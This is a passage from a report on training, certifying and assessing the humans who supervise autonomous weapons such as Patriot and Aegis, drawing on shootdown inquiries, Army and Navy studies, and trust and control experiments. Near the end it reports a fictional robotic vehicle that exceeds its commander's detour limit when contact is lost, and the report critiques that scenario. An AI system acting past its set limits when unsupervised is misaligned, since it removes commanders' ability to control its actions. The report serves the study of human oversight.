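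Deveraux's limit on how long a weapon may operate without human contact would help here. If the limit were 30 minutes, jamming could not keep a drone attacking under an outdated plan for longer than that. But an enemy who can jam the link for half an hour can also stop the drone from attacking. A commander who expects heavy jamming will therefore want a longer limit, even though nobody can check whether the plan still holds while the link is jammed.

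## Training and certifying commanders and operators

A supervisor who can recall a drone or take a gun out of automatic mode still has to know when to do so. That requires understanding how the weapon classifies what it detects, where it tends to make errors, which mode suits the situation, and when to distrust the display.

Operators need to learn when a system is prone to error, as well as how to change its mode, so that they know when to change it. In 2003, for example, Patriot's software could misclassify a friendly aircraft as a missile if the aircraft was coming in to land with a broken friend-or-foe (IFF) system. An operator who knows this can ask when aircraft are due back, suggest semi-automatic mode for those hours, and check a track's speed before trusting its symbol.

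Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators and had them rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8, compared with 4.3 for losing track of the mode and 3.0 for automation bias. Most soldiers said their training had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply accept the computer's firing recommendation. Warrant officers, the technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than the others did.

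The low score for automation bias could mean that training has improved, or that people are poor judges of their own bias. But the interviews suggested that operators often accept a wrong label because they don't know, for example, that a fault has degraded the radar. If so, teaching them how the radar fails may help more than warning them against trusting computers. Soldiers said they had learned much of this on their own, particularly on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. Some crews may therefore learn how the weapon fails only after they have begun using it in live operations.

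### Drill in procedures and practice in judgment

Drill works well for jobs whose steps come in a fixed order, such as setting up a Patriot battery, which an evaluator can score by time and errors. An air battle has no fixed order, because what the crew should do next depends on what it sees, and several sequences may work equally well. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that a trainee could pass the test for every task and still not understand the air battle. The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment".

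The Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". If trainers put the false missile track of 2003 into their exercises, crews will learn to recognise that particular track and it will no longer surprise them. Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to game it. Trainers therefore need many scenarios for each skill. The computer should probably be right in most of them, since a crew that meets a false missile in every exercise may learn to ignore real ones.

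Practice also needs an expert who explains why a decision was good or bad. Psychologists call this closely supervised training deliberate practice. Much of the unit training that Hawley and colleagues observed was closer to free play, in which crews fought through a scenario without close supervision. A crew training this way may destroy the right target for a bad reason and never find out. Trainees also need to be allowed to make mistakes, but the Army's usual progression from easy to hard exercises tends to prevent them.

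Drill is still useful because crews need to know the basic procedures before they can cope with the unexpected. A crew still looking for the right switch has little attention to spare for an odd track.

Some practice in judgment can be inexpensive. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, built a desktop course around an imaginary air-defence mission in the southeastern United States. It used only unclassified information and did not simulate Patriot's real capabilities. Soldiers rated their own skills before and after the course. Their ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six. This shows that soldiers found the course useful, but self-ratings can't show whether they would make better decisions at a real console.

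Long periods of monitoring are much harder to practise. Drzymala and colleagues write that Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time on deployment, but that training rarely includes long stretches of monitoring. An exercise full of targets prepares a crew for a sudden engagement but not for the hours of boredom before it.

### The Army laboratory's study of Patriot

Much of what is publicly known about Patriot training comes from a team at the Army Research Laboratory led by John Hawley. In 2004 Major General Vane of the Army's air-defence centre asked the laboratory to examine the human factors in the shootdowns. He worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation". The team spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss in Texas, and watching crews train and operate.

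Hawley described the team's findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The team identified two main causes. Engineers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result, a job people do badly. Crews had then come to rely on the system uncritically. The team traced the problem to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. It did not put most of the blame on the crews, who had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

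Investigators who already know about an accident can easily find causes that seem obvious, and this study had no comparison group of crews that had held their fire. But Hawley had warned of the same problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so the diagnosis was not just hindsight. The Defense Science Board also reached similar conclusions about operator control and training.

The team recommended redesigning the operators' role so that people, not the software, made the firing decisions. Like the board of inquiry, it also called for a re-examination of how much expertise the job required. The board considered Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

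### How long it takes to become competent

Hawley and colleagues assessed whether American crews trained for long enough by comparing them with Israeli Patriot officers and with American air traffic controllers who guide aircraft between airports. The figures date from around 2005, and those for US crews are estimates based on conversations with experts.

| Job | Time to qualify | How people spend it |
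|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months | About four months of courses, then as little as four months in a unit |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, then as little as four months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Service as an assistant, officer training, and a year in a unit with extensive simulation |
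| US air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then two to three years as an apprentice |

The table exaggerates the difference between the two countries' officers, because the Israeli total includes earlier service as an assistant and a general officers' course. Israeli assistants reached the higher of their two grades in 10 to 18 months, not much longer than the Americans' nine. The content of their courses differed more. Over half of the American assistants' course covered maintenance, which left less than ten weeks for the air battle, while the Israelis spent all six months of their courses on it.

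Hawley and colleagues also cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. This rule of thumb doesn't show how many mistaken engagements a second year of Patriot training would prevent. The researchers don't claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have found the right length of training, but their evidence suggests that the Army's figure reflected its course schedules and personnel system more than any measurement of how long people take to learn the job.

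### What had changed by 2017

The laboratory spent five more years working with the air-defence community on its recommendations. One result was a control setting called Weapon Safe, which required operators to explicitly approve each engagement. The setting prevented automatic fire without the drawbacks of keeping launchers on standby.

Training changed less. The team demonstrated deliberate practice to crews from a working Patriot unit, using separate training equipment and expert instructors, and the results were positive. Units could then buy the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. According to Armed Forces Journal, J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, said of the latest Patriot test that the system needed "a higher level of operator expertise that exceeds the current Army training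 standard".

By 2017, Hawley saw improvements. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and had added more oversight of firing decisions. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system about a doubtful label. But courses were not much longer, and operators still left their posts before becoming fully proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

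Hawley had also become unsure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and thought it unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. If Hawley is right, a commander should not treat a crew's certificate as sufficient reason to allow automatic fire in busy airspace.

Hawley cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as examples of organisations that stay highly reliable in complex and unpredictable conditions, partly because they study near misses and remain wary when things go well. These examples show that training and culture can achieve a great deal. However, air traffic controllers direct aircraft throughout their shift, so they practise constantly and soon learn from their mistakes, while a Patriot crew may wait months for a real engagement. Even with the same training and motivation as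 controllers, the crew could be slower to notice a rare error.

### Does training explain the difference between Patriot and Aegis?

Kahn and colleagues say training is one reason the Army leaned towards trusting Patriot while the Navy leaned towards human decisions on Aegis ships. The Army emphasised rote drills, whereas a 1991 Navy manual described watch-standers' training as "a never-ending process". The researchers conclude that an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can create automation bias in its crews or guard against it.

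Crews who are sceptical of a machine are not necessarily slower to fire, as the USS Vincennes disaster showed in 1988. The 1991 manual, written afterwards, still told crews who were short of time to assume that a contact was an enemy if it did not give the correct IFF reply. A crew following that instruction could fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, even though the manual had warned crews about faulty IFF equipment.

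The two services also work in different surroundings. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting ballistic missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war. There was little else to hit at that altitude, so it was reasonable to let the computer run the battle. Patriot applied similar logic in lower airspace, among friendly aircraft. On this account, the Army's main mistake was to use the mode in a setting it did not suit, and better training could only partly have compensated.

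Accident counts can't separate these explanations. The number of friendly aircraft a force shoots down because of computer errors is roughly *n* × *m*, where *n* is the number of times the computer labels a friendly aircraft hostile and *m* is the share of those errors the crew misses. Training mostly affects *m*, while airspace and software mostly affect *n*. In an invented example, Patriot crews who faced ten false labels and missed 20% of them would shoot down two aircraft, while Aegis crews who faced two and missed half would shoot down one. The Navy would have the better record even though its crews were much worse at catching errors. Nobody has published the real values of *n* and *m*.

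The Army's history suggests that training played some part. According to Hawley, the Army used less experienced Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War and gave them less training. The shootdowns followed in 2003, but the software and the air traffic had also changed by then. A better test would put Army and Navy crews through the same simulated engagements, or compare American and Israeli Patriot crews on identical scenarios. Without such a test, the most plausible reading is that crowded airspace produced many of the errors and weak training made crews less likely to catch them.

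### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, also trace it to the attack on the USS Stark. Because the Vincennes crew fired when it should have waited and the Stark's crew failed to defend itself, the programme could not simply teach people to be more cautious.

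Researchers spent the first seven years testing training methods and a decision-support display separately. They tried courses in critical thinking, teamwork and stress management, among others, mostly with teams of three or five people. Teaching everything they had developed would have taken about 12½ hours. For a final experiment, Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, reduced this to five and a half:

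- two and a half hours of computer lessons on decision-making, built around ambiguous incidents in a ship's combat information centre;
- half an hour on recognising good and bad teamwork, with a video and an instructor;
- two and a half hours of team scenarios, each with a briefing beforehand and a detailed review afterwards.

In the reviews, the team replayed the scenario and paused it at the hardest moments. In the Persian Gulf, for example, an aircraft could come within firing range of the ship while still in its own country's airspace, but the rules of engagement required the crew to check that the aircraft had left that airspace before issuing a warning. The team could discuss this conflict without time pressure and agree what to do next time. An instructor led the first review, and the student playing the captain led the second, so that crews would learn to correct themselves.

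The plan was to compare eight six-person teams that had both the training and the new display with eight that had neither. All participants were experienced officers on a Navy course, and each team would fight four 30-minute scenarios. This comparison could show whether the training and display worked in combination, but not how much the training contributed. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure.

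Johnston and colleagues write that the earlier experiments improved performance under stress, but they don't say by how much. A later paper, *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure*, also calls the programme a success. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* reports no conclusive evidence that the level of stress in its experiment's scenarios affected the teams. This raises a doubt about how far the results carry over to combat, because simulated stress that makes little difference to performance is a weak test of whether training protects people from the effects of stress in a real attack.

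The Navy nevertheless drew lessons that Army researchers adopted. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) lists three of them: crews need deep technical and tactical knowledge to understand a situation, they must practise adapting to ambiguous cases, and ships must train teams as well as individuals.

Even an effective course helps only if later crews take it and keep practising, and it is unclear whether the Navy kept applying the lessons of TADMUS. When the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in 2024, investigators blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a watch team that did not challenge the captain strongly enough. TADMUS had tried to teach this kind of teamwork more than two decades earlier.

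### What a certificate covers and when it goes out of date

A Patriot unit qualifies by working through twelve sets of tests called gunnery tables. Tables I to IV cover basic skills, V to VIII intermediate ones and IX to XII advanced ones. An evaluator told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that Table VIII is the certification a unit needs to deploy, so the intermediate level is enough for a real mission. Table VIII covers choosing and setting up a site, communications, maintenance and managing the air battle (Robertson, 2014, *ADA prepares for expeditionary force mission*). Units typically repeat it twice a year.

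A unit that passes Table VIII has shown that it can do many necessary things, but most of them have little to do with judging a doubtful track. Commanders could easily read too much into a pass. Hawley writes that before 2003, success in drills had in practice become the measure of whether a crew was ready.

A crew's certification can also remain valid after its members change. A Patriot engagement station has a crew of three. If each member has a 15% chance of leaving within six months, the chance that all three are still together after that time is only about 61%. The 15% rate is hypothetical, but Armed Forces Journal describes constant turnover in Patriot units. A replacement may be fully qualified and still not know how the others communicate under pressure.

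Other organisations tie certification more closely to the individual and the place. Israeli Patriot operators take periodic practical exams, and anyone who fails comes off alert duty automatically. American air traffic controllers must repeat on-the-job training when they move to another centre, although experienced ones may finish it faster. A similar rule for Patriot would require a crew in a new theatre to show that it understands the local air traffic before a commander lets it use automatic mode.

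New software creates a similar problem even when the crew and the location stay the same. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares followed a unit that was preparing to test a Patriot update meant to fix many of the weaknesses exposed in 2003. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. An update can therefore improve a weapon but, at least for a time, leave its crew less able to supervise it.

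Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to requalify users as technology changes. It is unclear from public accounts whether a major update cancels a Patriot crew's certificate. Retesting everyone after each small correction would be wasteful, so a reasonable rule would require a new test only when an update changes how the weapon classifies targets, what a mode does or what the display shows.

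### Whether commanders are tested too

Public descriptions of the gunnery tables present Table VIII as a test of the unit, and leave it unclear whether the commander who authorises the mode must pass any test. Testing only console operators would miss important mistakes like the one in the second Patriot shootdown, when the battalion's tactical director gave the mistaken order. Israel chose its tactical directors from qualified crews and gave them six more weeks of training.

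Under American policy, commanders are already expected to understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, and Deveraux has proposed a formal qualification for those who plan its use. A commander's test would need different exercises from an operator's. It could describe the air traffic, the likely threat and the condition of the crew, then ask the commander to choose a mode, an area and a time limit. Halfway through, the examiner could change an airline's route and see whether the commander noticed that the reasons for those choices no longer held.

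The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) collects recommendations from 49 people with technical, military, legal and political backgrounds. The project's toolkit calls training in how people interact with AI "particularly vital" for senior military decision-makers, though not only for them. Ingvild Bode, who leads the project at the University of Southern Denmark, also co-wrote the study of air-defence systems that called for more human control during use.

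The toolkit recommends that users keep practising how to cross-check a system's output and do exercises that include ambiguous cases and failures. They should also learn what to do if an enemy jams or hacks the system, and how several AI systems may affect one another. Training should change whenever the system or its purpose does. These recommendations fit the Patriot evidence well, but they are the participants' judgments, and the project did not test whether crews trained this way make fewer mistakes. The AutoPractices Project also notes that people find a system more predictable if its interface doesn't constantly change. Forces that want to update their software every few weeks may therefore have to keep the display stable.

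### Who would run training under the Autonomous Warfare Command

The US plans of autumn 2026 divide responsibility for training. The National Law Review identifies Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. The services would still build up the workforce. The Army's 1 October guidance calls for training formations among its new autonomous units and for more career fields in robotics and unmanned systems. Under the current directive on autonomous weapons, the military departments also certify operators.

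*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics careers. Vincent reports no deadline for a standard that commanders or operators must meet. If the task force trains people and the services certify them, somebody will have to decide whose standard applies and who can withdraw a qualification.

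Dedicated careers could solve one of Patriot's oldest problems, which is that operators have to move on just as they become good at the job. Hawley and colleagues recommended something similar in 2006, based on Army aviation, where warrant officers remain expert pilots throughout their careers while other officers move into command and staff posts. The benefit would be smaller if a robotics specialist changed to a different kind of drone every year.

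The schedule is the greater difficulty. The Army wants to field autonomous fires and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year, which ends that September, less than 22 months after the memo on careers. Israeli Patriot officers took at least 31 months to qualify. The first American crews may therefore have much less preparation, and their weapons are still changing. This gives their commanders another reason to start in semi-automatic mode.

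## How judgment can be assessed

A certificate is weak evidence of how a crew will treat a doubtful track. To find out, an assessor can examine the outcome, the decision or the process behind it. The outcome is what happened, such as whether the weapon hit a missile or an airliner. The decision is the choice somebody made, and it is judged on what they knew or should have found out by then. The process is how they reached it, including which facts they checked and whether they considered holding fire.

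Assessments of a decision can differ depending on whether they consider its compliance with the rules, its outcome or the evidence behind it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado during the 2003 invasion of Iraq followed the rules of engagement and still killed two friendly airmen. The officers who ignored fifteen missile symbols later in that war got a good outcome, but they acted on a general distrust of the system rather than on evidence about what those symbols represented.

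A bad decision can have a good outcome, because most careless decisions do no harm. Suppose a commander leaves a gun in automatic mode near an air route without checking the flight schedule, and this creates a 1 in 500 chance of a wrong shot on each watch. The commander still has an 82% chance of completing 100 watches without a wrong shot. A careful commander who cuts the risk to 1 in 5,000 has a 98% chance. A clean record over 100 watches is therefore poor evidence of care. Even after 1,000 watches, the careless commander would have about a 14% chance of a clean record.

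A record of human approvals is weak evidence of judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US statement to the Geneva experts about an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". Such an operator controls the weapon but exercises little or no judgment. An assessor can detect this only from cases in which the operator should refuse approval.

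### Telling tracks apart and being willing to fire

The number of correct answers a crew gives depends on both how well it can tell hostile tracks from harmless ones and how willing it is to fire when unsure. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, separates the two. It assumes that each track gives the crew a stronger or weaker impression of being hostile, and that the crew fires whenever this impression passes a threshold. Hostile tracks usually give stronger impressions than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. A better display or better training can reduce this overlap, while rules of engagement mostly move the threshold.

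Let *H* be the share of hostile tracks that the crew fires on, and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The distance between the two groups is *d′*, which is zero for a crew that is guessing. The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the groups, is *c*. A negative *c* means the crew fires on weaker evidence.

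In the following illustration, one crew sees 100 simulated tracks, 20 of them hostile, first under strict rules and then under permissive ones.

| Illustration | Strict rules | Permissive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks fired on, out of 20 | 18 (*H* = 0.90) | 19 (*H* = 0.95) |
| Harmless tracks fired on, out of 80 | 8 (*F* = 0.10) | 16 (*F* = 0.20) |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 90 | 83 |
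| *d′* | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | 1.65 + 0.84 = 2.49 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.40 |

The permissive rules made the crew more willing to fire but hardly affected its ability to tell hostile tracks from harmless ones. The crew made fewer correct decisions, but *d′* barely changed. If the crew had kept exactly the same ability and only moved its threshold to −0.40, it would have fired on about 19 hostile tracks and 15 harmless ones, which is close to what it did. More practice at reading the radar would therefore not undo the change.

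Neither number settles which rules are better. Under the permissive rules, operators stop one more attacker but fire on eight more harmless aircraft, so these rules do less harm only if letting an attacker through is more than eight times as bad as firing on a harmless aircraft. Trainers and engineers can't settle that question of value, but they can work to raise a low *d′*.

A real test would need more tracks. With only 20 hostile ones, the crew's true *d′* under the strict rules could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.4, and even the change in *c* could be due to chance. Ten times as many tracks under each set of rules would make the change in *c* clear. The formulas also give infinite values when a crew fires on every hostile track, because *z*(1) is infinite, so assessors have to adjust the score slightly.

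### Overriding the machine at the right times

The same reasoning applies to a crew that works with a computer's recommendations. Suppose a computer makes 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and crews A and B each override 30. Crew A overrides 12 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. Crew B overrides 3 of the wrong ones and 27 of the right ones. Both have an override rate of 15%, but crew A catches 60% of the computer's errors and rejects only 10% of its good advice. Crew B rejects 15% of each, as would be expected if it chose at random. An assessor therefore needs separate override rates for wrong and right recommendations.

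Even crew A made 26 mistakes, accepting 8 of the computer's errors and rejecting 18 of its right answers, while the computer alone would have made 20. The crew is still worth having if it prevented 12 shots at friendly aircraft and its own mistakes only caused short delays, but probably not if its mistakes let missiles through.

To measure these rates, assessors have to plant errors in the machine's advice on cases where they know the correct answer. They should also record each person's own answer before showing the advice. Otherwise they can't distinguish someone who rejected the machine's answer from someone who already had the right one. This problem probably inflated the figures for algorithm aversion among West Point cadets. In an air-defence cabin, however, the computer's label is on the screen from the start, and asking for an opinion first would change the task. Assessors could instead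 show the same tracks without labels to a similar crew and compare the two crews' decisions.

Asking people how much they trust the machine is easier but less informative. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, an experiment from 2026, put players in the role of a commander with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. They had 30 seconds for each decision and rated their trust in each adviser from 1 to 5. A player could rate an adviser 2 and still follow its advice every time because they had no time to think of a better option.

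### What the crew understood at the time

A crew can also make the right choice with a mistaken picture of the situation. Assessors can check for this with situation-awareness probes, in which they freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask the crew which tracks are closing on the ship, what mode the weapon is in, and what it will fire at if nobody does anything for the next 20 seconds. These questions test, in turn, whether people have noticed the facts, understood them and can predict what comes next.

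Questions like the last two are particularly useful for automatic weapons. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the tactical director ordered launchers to be ready without realising that the battery would then fire by itself. Asking such a question a minute earlier might have exposed the misunderstanding, but testing whether the director could give the order correctly would not have.

Pausing an exercise to question the crew interrupts their work and gives them time to think, and people soon learn to memorise what the examiner usually asks about. Assessors can instead ask the questions afterwards while replaying the recording, as crews did in the Navy's TADMUS training, but by then people may remember knowing things that they only worked out later. With either method, someone can answer every question correctly and still make a reckless decision.

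A machine's understanding is harder to test than a person's. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that research on shared understanding between people and robots has measured only what the people understand. There is no agreed definition of the machine's understanding and no agreed way to score it. An assessor can at least check whether the weapon's actions match what the crew predicted.

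### When there is no correct answer

Signal detection and override rates both require assessors to know the correct decision in each case. Many decisions about civilian harm have no agreed correct answer, since even experts disagree about proportionality. For these decisions, an assessor can compare a commander's judgments with those of a panel of experienced people who judge the same cases separately, with the same information and without knowing what happened.

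If a panel of twelve splits seven to five over a strike, either decision is within the range of reasonable opinion, but a commander who approves a strike that all twelve would refuse needs to explain the decision. Over many cases, the assessor can also compare how often the commander agrees with panel members to how often they agree with one another. If panel members agree with one another 75% of the time, a commander who agrees with them 72% of the time is about as typical as they are, and one who agrees only 50% of the time is much less typical.

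A lone dissenter may be right, having noticed something the others missed, so assessors should compare reasons as well as answers. The choice of panel also matters, given how differently American and Israeli officers answered when researchers surveyed them.

In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of trusted people. According to DARPA, ordinary methods of evaluating AI don't work for these decisions because they rely on people agreeing on the right outcome. The programme began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first.

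In this design, triage professionals read decisions made by a human, an untuned algorithm and an algorithm tuned to a particular way of deciding, without knowing which is which. They then say which decision-maker they would delegate to, as the programme's manager, Matt Turek, explained in I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*. Such tests need scenarios in which each answer reveals something about the person who chooses it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), for example, describes a triage dataset in which each possible answer corresponds to a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion.

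Results from 64 military medical staff appear in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. The researchers first measured four tendencies in each participant:

- how far they held patients' own responsibility for the situation against them;
- how far they favoured patients from their own unit;
- how much weight they gave to their own safety;
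- whether they would search for more casualties or stay with the ones they had.

Participants then saw decisions by AI systems, which resembled their own to different degrees, and rated how much they trusted each system. They trusted the more similar systems more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either a system tuned to match them or an untuned one, they chose the tuned system 85% of the time. The four scores also predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, such as the order in which they treated patients.

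Most of McVay and colleagues' participants were combat medics, which makes the results more relevant to the armed forces than those of, for example, Shortland, Cohn and colleagues' pilot triage study of 263 untrained civilians. But the method measures agreement, and people can agree on a bad decision. A medic who prioritises wounded comrades from the same unit will tend to trust a program that does the same, even if that priority is wrong.

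The medics were also choosing between two machines, so the 85% can't show whether they would rather have decided themselves. Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that in the second phase, on cybersecurity, DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions to AI, up from 60%. More delegation is an improvement only if people delegate the right decisions. Measuring how often they override the machine when it is right, and how often when it is wrong, would show whether they do. Nobody has yet tried the method on decisions to fire.

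### Dutch experiments on human control

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, proposed three measures of meaningful human control: whether people feel in control, whether the team of people and machines follows written ethical guidelines, and whether the team's behaviour fits the moral values of the people in it. On this view, a machine acting alone can still be under human control if people have instructed it beforehand and it does well on all three measures.

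The researchers explored the first measure with seven health professionals in a simulated pandemic. In each round, they had to assign each of 16 patients to intensive care, a ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Participants first worked alone and then with three kinds of computer agent. One gave advice. Another sorted the patients, handled the straightforward cases and left the moral dilemmas to the participant, who could change the division of work. The third made every decision, following priorities the participant had set in a questionnaire, and the participant could only watch.

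With the adviser, participants felt in control and strongly responsible for the patients, scoring 4.58 out of 5 on average. With the sorting agent, the score fell to 4.16, and most found it hard to keep track of events. With the autonomous agent, they felt neither in control nor responsible, although it was applying their own priorities, and several lost the motivation to supervise it. Few had time for the agents' explanations, and one participant said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

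This is a problem for anyone who wants commanders to exercise judgment mainly by setting limits in advance, because people who don't feel responsible for a machine may stop checking it. However, seven interviews can't establish how common the reaction is, and all participants met the three agents in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to it. The questionnaire was also crude. It asked whether to favour patients by age, profession, sex and family situation, and each answer changed a patient's score by a quarter of a point. A severely ill patient with none of the favoured characteristics could go to a ward while a less ill patient with all of them got intensive care. Participants had good reason to feel that four questions had not captured their values.

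A person's sense of control over a weapon can also differ from their actual control. An operator may find an override button reassuring even if it always works too late. A commander who has set sound limits may have no sense of control while the weapon operates within them.

Two years later, another TNO team dropped compliance with guidelines from the list and added "moral ability". Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, define this as having enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decision and understand its moral implications. For people who set limits beforehand, it means being able to predict the circumstances accurately enough. This ability is a better criterion for autonomous weapons than a feeling, and assessors can test it before anyone is harmed, for example by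 comparing a commander's forecast of local traffic with the actual traffic.

The team also invited eight soldiers to walk on a treadmill through a virtual town with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot, searching for victims of an explosion. The soldiers felt less in control when they could not see what the robot was doing. They valued control, but some did not want to have to approve many of the robot's actions. In a workshop a week later, they discussed which values mattered on such a mission and stressed that trust in a robot would take time and training. The exercise produced ideas for the next design but no scores for moral ability, so the measure remains a proposal.

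### Writing the judgment down beforehand

Limits set in advance are easier to assess if the commander has recorded them, with the reasons. Devitt (2023) proposes a document for this purpose, called an advance control directive, in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter with the same main title as Hepworth and colleagues' later paper. The directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

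Devitt suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each country:

1. what the system can do, including its weaknesses;
2. the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs;
3. the missions and limits that the directive authorises;
4. the legal and policy rules that apply;
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
6. who is responsible for what, from the manufacturer to soldiers near the system;
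7. safety procedures;
8. what to do if the system is damaged;
9. what the system must record for later review.

Commanders would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, and rehearse it in simulations that run at a speed people can follow. The simulations could slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, or speed up an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks. Commanders would also have to decide when the system should refrain from acting. In one of Devitt's examples, an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission comes across a stranded boat, and someone has to have decided beforehand whether it should give away its position to help.

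The best argument against the idea also comes from medicine. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change and real choices rarely match the ones they had imagined. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that forces can restrict a machine to a few functions for which planning is feasible, and that the machine won't revise the agreement. That helps more with a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship than with a drone looking for vehicles near a town, where the difficulty is that conditions in the town change.

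Even an imperfect directive would help an assessor, because it shows what the commander expected before anyone knew the result. The assessor can compare that expectation with the evidence available at the time. The directive also shows how carefully the commander prepared. Courts give more weight to a care directive when the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with doctors, and Devitt would apply the same standard to commanders. A commander who signed after receiving only part of the relevant information could not be fully responsible for what followed.

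Staffs may try to protect themselves by writing directives with limits so wide that nothing could breach them. A reviewer could check for this by asking what the directive ruled out. If it allowed every target, area and hour within the weapon's capability, the signed directive records very little of the commander's judgment.

### When a machine interprets the commander's intent

Hepworth and colleagues use "meaningful human command" for a looser arrangement than Devitt's directive, which sets out the permitted actions in advance. They base it on mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates a purpose and some limits and lets them work out how to achieve it. A robot would receive its orders in much the same way and choose many of its actions itself.

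They illustrate this with a fictional robotic vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital during a battle. The commander picks one of three routes and sets the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. It must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust forces it to slow down, which adds 2–3%, so it carries on and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when contact returns, and the soldier arrives safely.

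Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, and for an ambulance they may be right. An assessor would still want to know whether 5% was a limit or only a point at which to report. The commander's approval doesn't show which, since it came after the vehicle had set off on the detour and while the soldier was still stable. If the soldier had died on the longer route, the same order might have looked dangerously vague.

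With an armed vehicle, the ambiguity would be much more serious. A weapon that relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact would defeat their purpose and conflict with the US rule that it must break off or get further input. Commanders who give a weapon orders of this kind should therefore specify which limits it may never exceed and what it must do if nobody answers.

The two proposals also differ on whom to hold to account. Devitt insists on tying each use of force to particular people. Hepworth and colleagues want humans to remain accountable but place more weight on the controls and norms of the whole unit. Their approach reflects the fact that several people usually contribute to a mistake. But if a wrongful attack is blamed on the unit's controls, the people who approved those controls might not be held to account.

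### Reviewing an incident without being misled by the result

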